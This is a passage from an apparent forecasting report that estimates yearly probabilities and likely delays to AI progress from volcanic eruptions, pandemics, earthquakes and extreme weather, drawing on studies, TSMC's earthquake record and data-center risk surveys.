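In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021), Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole applied similar reasoning to smaller eruptions. They identified seven "pinch points", including Taiwan, the Luzon Strait and the Strait of Malacca, where volcanoes lie close to important shipping lanes, air routes or undersea cables. They argued that a moderate eruption in one of these places could do more economic damage than a much larger one somewhere remote.

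The argument is convincing for short disruptions. The January 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai cut Tonga's only international cable, and repairs took about five weeks. The main centers of AI development are less vulnerable because they have many cables, ports and airports. The events of 2010, 2021 and 2022 would each have delayed AI progress by days at most.

A moderate eruption would probably have to damage chip factories to delay AI progress by months. The Tatun volcanoes stand on the edge of Taipei, roughly 80 kilometers from TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu. Heavy ash in Hsinchu could clog air filters, contaminate water and short out power lines. However, Tatun has not erupted in recorded history, and the factories would still be standing once the ash was cleared.

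### Yearly rates and delays

The volcanic estimate covers two kinds of eruption. For a VEI 7 eruption anywhere in the world, the central estimates are a 0.15% chance per year and a 20% chance that the eruption would disrupt AI, which multiply to a yearly risk of 0.03%. The 20% is a judgment, and anything from 5% to 50% is defensible.

A VEI 6 eruption has a 1–2% chance of happening each year, but it would disrupt AI progress only if it happened in certain places. Samotsvety estimates a roughly 1–4% chance that the next one will be within 100 kilometers of a very large city, and only some of those cities matter to AI. If a VEI 6 eruption has a 1% chance of disrupting AI progress, it adds about 0.015% to the annual risk, for a total of roughly 0.05%. Replacing that 1% with 0.5% and 5%, and using the extremes for VEI 7, gives a range of 0.01% to 0.2% a year.

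Halving the growth of compute for eight months would delay AI by about four months. In a milder case, losing a quarter of that growth for four months would delay AI by one month. If an eruption damaged factories or caused a long economic crisis, and developers lost two-thirds of that growth for three years, the delay would be two years.

| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly rate of an asteroid impact that disrupts AI development | 0.00001% | 0.0002% | 0.005% |
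| Delay if it happens | 6 months | 2 years | 10 years |
| Yearly rate of an eruption that disrupts AI development | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Delay if it happens | 1 month | 4 months | 2 years |

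## Estimate the risk from pandemics

A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a roughly 1–3% chance of occurring each year, which makes it about three times as likely as a repeat of the 1859 solar storm. But AI advanced quickly throughout COVID-19, so a forecaster should not count every such pandemic as a disruption to AI progress. Most of the risk comes from diseases more damaging than COVID-19, including engineered ones, possibly made with the help of AI.

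### Estimating a rate from past epidemics

Counting only the worst pandemics gives a very rough estimate of the risk. Between the 1918 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, the world had at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks, all far less deadly than COVID-19, according to *Global health 2050*. That leaves one pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 in the 107 years since the 1918 influenza ended, a rate of about 0.9% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02% to 5%.

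Data on smaller epidemics can narrow that range. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) listed 476 epidemics since 1600 and analyzed the 395 that occurred by 1945. They left out later epidemics because they wanted to know how diseases spread without vaccines and modern treatments, which ended many of the later ones. For 182 of the 395, historians had recorded both the duration and the number of deaths. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and the remaining 105 had no usable death toll.

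They measured each epidemic's intensity, which is deaths per year divided by the world's population. COVID-19 was causing about 2.5 million reported deaths a year when they wrote, or 0.33 deaths per 1,000 people. The 1918 influenza reached 5.7 per 1,000.

They then fitted the kind of curve that solar physicists use for extreme storms. The share of epidemics with an intensity above i is

0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

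The 0.38 is the share of epidemics that passed the lowest intensity on the curve, 0.001 per 1,000. The formula gives a share of about 2.6% for epidemics more intense than COVID-19 and about 0.35% for those more intense than the 1918 influenza. The tail is very heavy, so among large epidemics, one that is twice as intense is only about 1.6 times rarer.

Marani and colleagues combined this curve with the number of epidemics that began each year to get a yearly chance. That number varied ninefold over the centuries, so they used only the years 2000 to 2019 to estimate present-day risk. Their results imply roughly two new epidemics every three years.

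| Event | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Average wait | Chance per year | If new epidemics became three times as common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19, from reported deaths | 0.33 | 59 years | 1.7% | About 5% |
| COVID-19, if nobody had restricted its spread | 2.63 | 209 years | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years | 0.25% | 0.8% |

The middle row adjusts for the restrictions of 2020, since most epidemics in the record spread without anything like them. Marani and colleagues multiplied COVID-19's deaths by eight because modelers thought that, without the restrictions, up to eight times as many people would have died in some countries. Their 38% chance of experiencing such a pandemic in a 100-year lifetime comes from this row, not from the 59-year figure. Eight is probably too high for the world as a whole, so the average wait for a disease as dangerous as COVID-19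 should be between 59 and 209 years.

They expect the rates to rise because environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animals that carry unfamiliar diseases. Earlier research found that small outbreaks of new diseases became much more common between 1940 and 2000. If the number of epidemics that begin each year tripled, perhaps over several decades, the chance of an extreme one would roughly triple too.

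That conclusion depends on the mix of small and large epidemics staying the same, but better vaccines and surveillance could stop more outbreaks while they are small. Another reason for some caution is that, by the same method, a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was more than four times as likely around 1918 as it is now, because more epidemics started each year then.

### Newer estimates

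*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, uses simulations to fill the gaps in the historical record. Their model covers how diseases jump from animals to people, how travelers spread them and how governments respond. They simulated the next year 100,000 times and estimated a 2–3% chance that it would bring a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. They consider their results a lower bound, partly because they left out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and diseases unknown to science.

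The gap between this estimate and the historical one is wider than it looks, because Madhav and colleagues count unreported deaths. They put COVID-19's direct toll in 2020 and 2021 at 11 to 12 million, about twice the reported number. At that intensity, roughly 0.74 per 1,000, Marani and colleagues' curve gives a rate of about 1% a year instead of 1.7%. The simulations therefore suggest a risk two or three times as high as the historical record does.

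Other recent publications quote similar numbers. *Born Too Soon* gives a 23% chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within ten years, and *Broad-acting antivirals* gives 22–28%, or 2.5–3.3% a year. Both repeat existing estimates, so they add little independent evidence. A central rate of 2% a year, with a range of 1% to 3%, covers most of the disagreement among the estimates.

Estimates of average deaths are less useful for forecasting AI, because they don't show how often a pandemic is severe enough to disrupt chip production or research. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, expected influenza pandemics to kill an average of 720,000 people a year, while Madhav and colleagues' average for influenza and coronaviruses together is 2.5 million. A few very large events can dominate such averages. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticizes another estimate,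 of 3.3 million deaths a year, because including the 1918 influenza raised it almost tenfold.

### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

The most serious new outbreak in late 2026 is an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Officials declared it on May 15, and by November it was the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record (Xinhua, *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning amid rising infections*, 2026). The country had confirmed 12,021 cases and 5,904 deaths by November 24 (Xinhua, *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute*, 2026), and the death toll passed 6,000 within a week (Euronews, *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo*, 2026). Armed attacks have forced health workers to suspend operations in some areas.

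The epidemic is a catastrophe for the region but very unlikely to slow AI development. Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill, so it is much easier to contain than a respiratory virus in places with working hospitals. Kenya and Nigeria also had cases, but both had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, Ebola and similar fevers kill an average of 26,000 people a year, about 1% of the figure for respiratory pandemics. Nearly half of the confirmed patients in the Congo have died, but a disease's fatality rate alone is a poor guide to how much it would disrupt the world economy.

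### What COVID-19 did to AI development

COVID-19 is the only severe pandemic since companies began training large AI models, and it badly disrupted the chip industry. Carmakers canceled chip orders in early 2020 while people working from home bought more laptops, so chip factories were already full when demand for cars recovered. A fire at a Japanese factory and a winter storm in Texas made the resulting shortage worse. The US Commerce Department found that a typical chip buyer's inventory fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' in 2021.

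| | Before or early in the pandemic | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical wait for a chip order | About 3 months | About 6 months (2022) |
| World chip sales | $412 billion (2019) | $556 billion (2021) |
| TSMC's capital spending | $15 billion (2019) | $30 billion (2021) |
| Nvidia's data-center sales | $3 billion (year to January 2020) | $10.6 billion (year to January 2022) |
| Operations used to train OpenAI's leading model | 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3, 2020) | About 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4, 2023) |
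| Time horizon of OpenAI's leading model | About 2 seconds (GPT-2, 2019) | About 5 minutes (GPT-4, 2023) |

Factories sold more chips than before, but demand grew faster than supply and caused a shortage. It was worst for the older kinds of chip used in cars and appliances. Nvidia, whose processors most AI developers were using, more than tripled its data-center sales in two years, although part of the increase came from buying a networking company.

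Laboratories closed, but this mattered less in AI than in most sciences. In a survey of American and European scientists in April 2020, Kyle Myers and colleagues found that the average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Chemists and biologists lost much more research time than computer scientists, who could usually work from home.

Investment also held up. Governments and central banks responded to the pandemic with heavy spending and very low interest rates, which made it easier for technology companies to raise money.

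Training compute for OpenAI's leading model grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while many industries were still short of chips. METR's measurements imply that the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, about as fast as in the following two years.

These figures are good evidence against a delay of a year or more, but weak evidence against one of a few months. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a three-month delay leaves it about 26% shorter than it would have been, and METR's estimates for individual models are not precise enough to detect that difference. The pandemic might even have sped up AI progress by encouraging investment in chips and cloud computing.

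### A deadlier disease

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) calls COVID-19 a "mild" pandemic and argues that a severe one could delay advanced AI by many years. The factories and power stations that AI depends on never lost a large share of their workers during COVID-19, so AI's smooth progress through that pandemic does not refute the argument.

COVID-19 mostly killed old people, but the 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults. A similar disease today would kill more of the people who run chip factories than COVID-19 did, and fear could keep many others at home. A factory can operate with somewhat fewer workers, but it has to stop below some minimum, and COVID-19 provides little evidence about what that minimum is.

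Taiwan was also fortunate to have recorded only about a dozen COVID-19 deaths by the end of April 2021, so its chip industry worked almost normally through the first year of the pandemic. In June 2021, infections spread among workers at King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese chip-testing company, and it stopped production for two days. A disease that Taiwan could not keep out would be much harder for the industry to withstand.

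AI developers now buy a far larger share of the world's advanced chips than they did in 2020. At that time they needed little of the total supply and could outbid other buyers for it, but today a fall in production would affect them directly. However, they now depend less on human researchers.

Simulations leave it uncertain how bad a truly massive pandemic would be. Madhav and colleagues point out that it might cause society to collapse, or provoke a much stronger public response than their model assumes, such as mass quarantine. Mass quarantine would save lives but might delay AI longer by stopping more factories.

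### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate

As part of a ten-step forecast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that a pandemic would delay "transformative AGI" past 2043. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor.

They first considered natural pandemics. They took Marani and colleagues' prediction that extreme epidemics could become three times as common, and rounded the resulting chance of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza to 1% a year, or 18% over 20 years. After allowing for the chance that vaccines would arrive quickly, the delay would be short, or transformative AGI would come first, they estimated a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would cause a missed deadline. This implies that about 28% of such pandemics would cause a miss.

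For engineered pandemics, they converted several long-range forecasts to the same period:

- A 2008 survey gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill over a billion people by 2100, which comes to about 2.3% by 2042.
- A forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of one killing at least 1% of humanity by 2050, or about 2% by 2042.
- Toby Ord gave a 3% chance of one causing an existential catastrophe within a century. They treated this as an extinction risk of about 0.6% over 20 years, then multiplied by ten because a pandemic could derail AI without killing everyone, which gives 6%.

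From this range of 2–6%, they considered going lower, because AGI might come before the pandemic, and higher, because better biotechnology might make an attack easier. They settled on 5%. The chance that neither kind of pandemic causes a miss is then

95% × 95% = 90%

The estimate for natural pandemics is probably too high. Marani and colleagues expected the tripling to take decades, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied it from the start. At today's rate of one in 400 years, the chance of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza in 20 years is about 5%, and if 28% of those caused a miss, the risk would be 1.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also made an error in their table of forecasts, which lists a 66.8% chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 within 20 years at a yearly risk of 2%. That is the chance of avoiding one, and the chance of having one is 33%.

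A 10% risk over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, but forecasters with short timelines can't simply reuse that rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period, so even a modest delay could push it past the deadline. Someone who expects it in 2030 faces fewer years of risk, and only a delay of more than a decade would make it miss 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the risk estimates substantially.

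### Engineered pandemics and AI progress

A constant hazard rate is a bad assumption for engineered pandemics because AI can change the rate. Better AI could make dangerous biological work easier, which would raise the chance of an attack or an accident. It could also help scientists detect outbreaks sooner and develop vaccines and drugs faster.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) converts forecasts from a later report on the same tournament into yearly rates. The participants included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and specialists in the subject. The figures below are for a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

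| Type of pandemic | Forecasters | Yearly chance, 2023–2030 | Yearly chance, 2030–2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | Superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| Natural | Specialists | 0.14% | 0.21% |
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Engineered | Specialists | 0.18% | 0.35% |

Both groups expected the risk from engineered pandemics to rise after 2030 and fall again after 2050. Clancy treats this as weak evidence, because individual forecasts varied widely and the tournament had only 14 biosecurity specialists.

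More recent surveys cover smaller disasters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues found a similar median of 0.3% for 2028. The median fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned that AI models from mid-2025 had given beginners no significant help in a laboratory trial. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, so that result is only mildly reassuring. The forecasters also disagreed widely. Before seeing the result, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

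Suppose the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% until AI reaches the dangerous capabilities and 1.5% afterwards. If AI already has them and the milestone is three years away, the total risk before the milestone is about 4%. If AI gets them in five years and the milestone is twelve years away, the risk is about 11%, because the dangerous period lasts seven years instead of three. But if new countermeasures brought the rate back down to 0.3% after three dangerous years, the risk in the slower case would be about 7%. Most of these epidemics would be too small to disrupt AI, but the same reasoning applies to larger ones. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the risk separately for fast and slow AI progress.

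*Pandemic preparedness and response* cites a model in which the chance of another pandemic as devastating as COVID-19 within ten years falls from 27.5% to 8.1% if effective vaccines are available within 100 days of a pathogen's discovery. The first COVID-19 vaccines were approved 326 days after scientists sequenced the virus's genome. AI could help design vaccines, but companies would still have to test, manufacture and distribute them, and factories could close in the meantime. Faster vaccines would probably do more to shorten a delay in AI development than to prevent one.

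### The yearly rate and the delay

The central estimate for natural pandemics at least as deadly as COVID-19 is 2% a year. On Marani and colleagues' curve, about 15% of pandemics at least as intense as COVID-19 would match or exceed the intensity of the 1918 influenza. If 15% disrupted AI development, the yearly risk would be 0.3%. Some of the worst pandemics might cause little delay, and some milder ones might cause more than COVID-19 did, so the share could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 40%. Multiplying the lowest share by a pandemic rate of 1% a year, and the highest by 3%, gives a range of 0.05% to 1.2% a year.

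Engineered pandemics add about 0.1% a year to the risk, between the superforecasters' and the specialists' rates in the tournament. A low estimate is 0.02%, half of the superforecasters' current rate. A high estimate is 0.3%, roughly the specialists' average for the next ten years. Forecasts that extend into the 2040s should use a figure nearer the high end, unless countermeasures improve faster than the threat grows.

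The low estimate of the delay is one month, as for eruptions. Losing half of the growth in compute for a year would delay AI by six months. If a very deadly disease stopped this growth for three years, the delay would be three years, or longer if existing data centers also had to shut down.

These rates exclude pandemics that AI developers would handle as easily as they handled COVID-19, so adding the rates to a trend that includes the COVID-19 years should cause little double counting.

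| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly rate of a pandemic that disrupts AI development | 0.07% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Delay if it happens | 1 month | 6 months | 3 years |

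## Estimate the risk from earthquakes, extreme weather and climate change

Earthquakes and storms interrupt chip factories and data centers far more often than solar storms or pandemics do, but most interruptions last only hours or days. The main danger to AI progress is a strong earthquake very close to Taiwan's most advanced chip factories. Extreme weather is a smaller threat, and climate change will increase it slowly.

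### Slow trends and sudden events

A warmer climate can affect AI development through higher average temperatures, which raise the cost of cooling data centers year after year, and through floods or record heat waves, which can shut data centers down within hours.

Gradual climate change mostly adds to costs. Extreme heat, drought and other climate hazards could add $81 billion a year to data centers' costs worldwide by 2035, according to the World Economic Forum's *The $3.3 trillion climate question* (2025). Allianz Commercial's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026) projects that annual investment in data centers will pass $1 trillion as early as 2027. The added cost would be less than a tenth of that investment, which might slow construction a little but would not stop AI development.

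Rising temperatures matter for AI timelines because they make sudden failures more common. In July 2022, temperatures in the UK passed 40°C for the first time, and cooling systems failed at Google and Oracle data centers in London. First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) classifies heat, like drought, as a "chronic" risk, its term for slow stresses, but these outages began suddenly and lasted hours.

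A forecaster can treat climate change as a rising hazard rate. DataCenterNews described modeling in which the average risk of damage to planned data centers in Europe rises by 289% by 2100, or just under 2% a year. If a certain kind of storm has a 1% chance of happening this year and the rate grows by 2% annually, the chance of at least one in ten years is 10.4%, compared with 9.5% at a constant rate. Over forty years it is 45%, compared with 33%. Climate change therefore hardly affects a forecast for the early 2030s, but it adds noticeably to the risk in forecasts that extend decades ahead.

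Insured losses are a poor measure of this growth. Losses from severe thunderstorms have risen by about 8% a year since 2008, but much of that increase comes from people building more property, and more expensive property, in the storms' path.

Abrupt climate shifts could add to the risk later in the century. The best known is a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat towards northern Europe. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expected no abrupt collapse before 2100, but had only medium confidence in this. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that a collapse would occur between 2025 and 2095. The cooling would probably take decades to develop fully, and it would threaten AI progress mainly through its effects on harvests and politics, as a large eruption would. Someone who expects a milestone before 2040 can reasonably leave this risk out of their forecast.

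### Six earthquakes at chip factories

Climate change has no meaningful effect on large earthquakes, so their past frequency is a better guide to the future than that of extreme weather. The table shows how six large earthquakes affected TSMC. The first five struck Taiwan, and the sixth struck Kumamoto in Japan, where TSMC also has a factory.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | TSMC's losses | Recovery |
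| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1999 | 7.5 | NT$2.8 billion in sales | 90% of equipment ready after a week |
| February 2016 | 6.4 | At most 1% of the quarter's shipments | Over 95% of tools in 2–3 days (forecast) |
| April 2024 | 7.4 | NT$3 billion after insurance | Over 70% of tools in 10 hours, all within 3 days |
| January 2025 | 6.4 | NT$5.3 billion after insurance, up to 20,000 wafers affected | 2 days at the main advanced factory, longer at another |
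| December 2025 | 7.0 | Some wafers, number unknown | Nearly full output in about 2 days (forecast) |
| July 2026 | 7.1 | Unknown | 7 days or less |

After the 1999 earthquake, the power outage did more to stop production than building damage did. Semiconductor Digest reported that TSMC received only 25% of its usual power on the third day and full power on the fifth. It put TSMC's wafer production at 90% of normal by the eighth day. But TSMC (1999) said that day that 90% of its equipment was ready and that it expected wafer processing to reach only 80% of normal by the end of the month.

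Another Taiwanese chipmaker, UMC (1999), expected to lose 25% of its September revenue and 12.5% of its October revenue, or about 11 days of normal sales in total.

Few chipmakers had bolted their machines to the floor in 1999, so they could slide or topple. TSMC later anchored its equipment, installed dampers that reduce shaking by 15–20%, and added an early-warning system in 2015, according to Fortune (2024). During the April 2024 earthquake, its factories kept their power and its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, escaped damage, TrendForce reported. Micron's memory-chip plant in Taoyuan fared worse, reportedly scrapping more than 60% of the wafers it was processing, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake*.

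The January 2025 earthquake released about a thirtieth as much energy as the one in April 2024, but it cost TSMC 77% more. Magnitude measures an earthquake's size at its source, while damage depends on the shaking at the factory, and the smaller earthquake was closer to TSMC's plants in Tainan. Even so, *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* (Tom's Hardware) put the company's average output at around 37,000 wafers a day, so the worst estimate of the damage, 20,000 wafers, was about half a day's production. TSMC (2025) did not change its outlook for the year.

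### What these earthquakes did not test

TSMC's recoveries show that it can cope with moderate shaking, but none of these earthquakes shook its most advanced factories very hard. In December 2025, the shaking reached level four in Hsinchu on a scale that goes up to seven. It reached only two or three at the southern factories that make most of TSMC's advanced chips, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025).

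The 2026 Kumamoto earthquake was closer to a real test. *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto* (Chen, 2026) reported shaking of 5+ on Japan's scale at TSMC's factory and 7, the maximum, in two nearby communities. The factory was fully back to normal a week later, according to *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). However, it makes only older types of chip and has less than 3% of TSMC's capacity, so the rest of the company could send help.

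Two older cases in Japan suggest what a worse earthquake could do. Sony's image-sensor factory, in the same town as TSMC's, took more than three months to return to full production after the Kumamoto earthquakes of 2016. The great earthquake of March 2011 shut a Renesas car-chip factory for almost three months.

An advanced factory might take longer to repair because its EUV machines are hard to replace. ASML, the only company that makes them, sold fewer than 50 in 2024. If an earthquake ruined 25, replacing them could take half a year, even if every other chipmaker agreed to wait.

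### Data centers in the path of storms

The insurer MS Amlin reviewed more than 670 data centers that US developers were planning or building in 2026. It found that 56%, accounting for nearly $800 billion of investment, were in states highly exposed to at least one kind of natural disaster. Actuarial Post's *51% of planned US data centres at risk of destructive storms* and Insurance Business' *$670 billion in planned US data centers face high storm risk* give the details.

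| Hazard | Share of planned data centers in high-risk states | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tornadoes, large hail and damaging winds | 51% | $670 billion |
| Winter storms | 27% | $440 billion |
| Hurricanes | 21% | $340 billion |
| Earthquakes | 3% | $12 billion |

The shares add up to more than 56% because some states face several hazards. MS Amlin also counted 320 facilities in the first row, which is about 48% of 670, not 51%.

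The 56% figure is based on whole states, so it doesn't measure the chance that a disaster will hit a data center. A tornado may destroy one building in Texas and leave almost every other building in the state untouched. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) used counties instead and still found that about 40% of US capacity could be in places with at least three days of significant tornadoes a year. Even in those counties, most tornadoes will miss any given site.

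Claims so far have been small compared with the cost of the largest sites. Allianz Commercial describes single losses of $50 million to $100 million at very large data centers, from causes such as fire and damage to outdoor cooling equipment, while one AI campus can cost more than $20 billion to build. But the record is short because only a few of the largest new campuses are fully operating. In the insurer Zurich's US data-center construction business, severe weather has been the leading cause of loss for three years, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge*.

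### The heat wave of July 2026

Heat can threaten many data centers at once because they share a power grid. On June 27, 2026, the grid operator PJM asked the US Department of Energy for emergency powers. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and its region includes the data centers of Northern Virginia.

The department agreed on June 30. Its order allowed PJM to make data centers and other large users run their backup generators as a last resort before cutting off other customers. PJM's request covered sites that use at least 50 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). Forecast peak demand rose to 166,304 megawatts, slightly above the summer record from 2006.

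The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) says that PJM nearly had to use its new authority on the evening of July 2, and it extended the arrangement to July 7. If PJM had used it, a data center with enough generators to meet all its needs could have kept training AI models, while one whose generators met only part of its needs would have had to cut back for a few hours.

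Backup systems are less dependable in a long regional emergency. First Street points out that they rely on outside supplies of fuel and water, which can run short at the same time as electricity. Nobody knows how well the generators would perform if a grid operator called on all of them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* says it is unclear how much they have run under such orders.

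The Congressional Research Service's list of events that led to emergency orders includes ten heat waves in 2026, compared with five from 2000 to 2025. The list counts grid regions separately, and the energy secretary had offered in January to issue orders for backup generators, so the increase doesn't show that dangerous heat suddenly became far more common. Data centers are the main reason electricity demand is growing so fast in PJM's region, so the AI industry is helping to make its own power supply less secure.

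### Drought and the limits of cooling

A traditional server rack needs 5 to 15 kilowatts of power, but a rack of AI servers can need more than 100. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so AI servers have to shut down soon after their cooling fails. Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water. If a city cuts their water supply during a drought, they may have to switch to another cooling method or close temporarily, according to Swiss Re. Methods that save water often use more electricity, which may also be scarce in hot weather.

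First Street estimates that 54% of the world's data-center capacity is in markets with at least 50 days a year above 90°F (32°C) or at least 15 consecutive weeks of drought. The share is 89% in Asia and the Pacific. These data centers already operate in such conditions, so the figures are more useful for estimating future costs than the chance of a long shutdown.

Chip factories also need a lot of very pure water. During Taiwan's severe drought of 2021, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland, while TSMC brought in water by truck and kept its factories running. Droughts develop over months, so companies have time to prepare and governments have time to decide whose water to cut. A longer drought could still force factories to reduce production, especially if farmers and households refused to accept further restrictions.

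### When a storm hits a supplier

A storm far from any data center could do more harm if it cut off the supply of a material that chipmakers can't easily get elsewhere. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and halted production at its two quartz producers. The town supplies most of the world's very pure natural quartz, which is used to make the crucibles that hold molten silicon for chip wafers. The larger producer, Sibelco, restarted after about two weeks, and existing stocks helped prevent a serious chip shortage. The flood is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the mines closed for a year.

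The 2011 floods in Thailand did much more damage to the computer industry. Thailand made roughly 40% of the world's hard drives, and worldwide shipments fell by more than a quarter in the last three months of the year and took more than six months to recover. A similar flood in a place that makes an essential part for AI servers could delay new data centers by months, although manufacturers might find substitutes, as they did during the helium shortage of 2026.

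### Whether companies can move their computing

Companies can usually move their work away from a damaged data center, so local damage should have little effect on overall AI progress. Swiss Re says that a $20 billion campus can cost $40 billion with its computing equipment installed, and cites forecasts that the five largest cloud companies' capital spending will exceed $600 billion in 2026. Losing a $40 billion campus would equal about 7% of that year's spending, or about three and a half weeks' worth.

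The risk is greater where companies build several campuses close together. Swiss Re gives Virginia and Abilene, Texas, as examples, and warns that one regional disaster could hit many sites within about 20 miles of each other. A tornado would probably hit only a few of them, but a hurricane or a long blackout might affect most.

An individual developer could also depend heavily on one campus. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, with 40 for research and 60 for customers, and a storm destroys a campus that holds 20 of the research units. It could keep its research going by taking 20 units from its customers, who would lose a third of their compute. A very large training run is harder to move because its chips have to exchange data constantly over fast connections, so the developer would need to find another site that was big enough and clear it of other work.

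This problem may be smaller than the new campuses' size suggests, because Anthropic trained some of its most advanced models with fairly small runs. Competition also limits the delay. If the leading developer loses four months but its closest rival is two months behind, the milestone is delayed by at most two months.

### Yearly rates and delays

Western Taiwan, where the chip factories are, has had four earthquakes of about magnitude 7 or more since 1900, in 1906, 1935, 1941 and 1999. That is about 3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 8%. Most such earthquakes would be too far away or do too little damage to shut down the advanced factories for months. If one in ten shut them down for months, the yearly risk would be 0.3%. The one in ten is a judgment, and a share anywhere from 3% to 15% is defensible.

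Japan adds to the risk because it makes many of the chemicals and silicon wafers that chip factories use. Official estimates of the chance of a magnitude 8 or 9 earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern coast, range from 20% to more than 90% over 30 years, or about 0.7% to 8% a year. At a middle rate of 3% a year, and with a 3% chance that such an earthquake would disrupt AI development, the added risk is about 0.1% a year. If the chance of disruption is 1% to 10%, the total risk from both countries is about 0.03% to 2% a year.

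The low estimate of the delay is one month, the same as for eruptions. Halving the growth of compute for six months would delay AI by three months. If an earthquake ruined many EUV machines and compute growth fell by three-quarters for two years, the delay would be 18 months.

The weather estimate is less certain. Since 2000, one weather event, the Thai floods, has badly damaged the supply of an important computer part, which suggests a rate of about 4% a year. If 3% of such events disrupted AI development, the yearly risk would be about 0.1%. A range of 0.02% to 0.5% allows for storms that disable groups of data centers. Losing a quarter of compute for eight months would delay AI progress by two months, and losing half of the growth in compute for two years would delay it by a year.

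These rates exclude ordinary interruptions like those at TSMC in 2024 and 2025, which are already part of the trend in AI progress. The weather rates apply to the next decade or so and should rise by about 2% a year in forecasts that run past 2040.

| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly rate of an earthquake that disrupts AI development | 0.03% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Delay if it happens | 1 month | 3 months | 18 months |
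| Yearly rate of extreme weather that disrupts AI development | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Delay if it happens | 1 month | 2 months | 12 months |

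## Check small probabilities and allow for unlisted shocks

The yearly rates for solar storms, eruptions and asteroids depend partly on a judgment about how likely each event is to disrupt AI development, and nobody has seen enough of these events to learn whose judgment is good. Other people's estimates are only a weak check because they have the same problem.

### What forecasters say across hazards

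In 2024, seven Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance that each calamity on a list would directly kill more than 1 million people in any single year of the next ten. The last column shows their answers converted to constant yearly rates.

| Calamity | Chance in ten years | Range | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War | 23% | 18–40% | 2.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% | 2.5% |
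| "The unexpected" | 21% | 15–30% | 2.4% |
| World War III | 12% | 5–40% | 1.3% |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% | 1.1% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% | 0.25% |
| Biological or chemical accident | 2.4% | 0.8–10% | 0.24% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% | 0.22% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2–2% | 0.1% |
| US civil war | 0.92% | 0.05–3% | 0.09% |
| Financial crisis | 0.59% | 0.2–2% | 0.06% |
| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066–0.71% | 0.02% |
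| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | None given | 0.002% |

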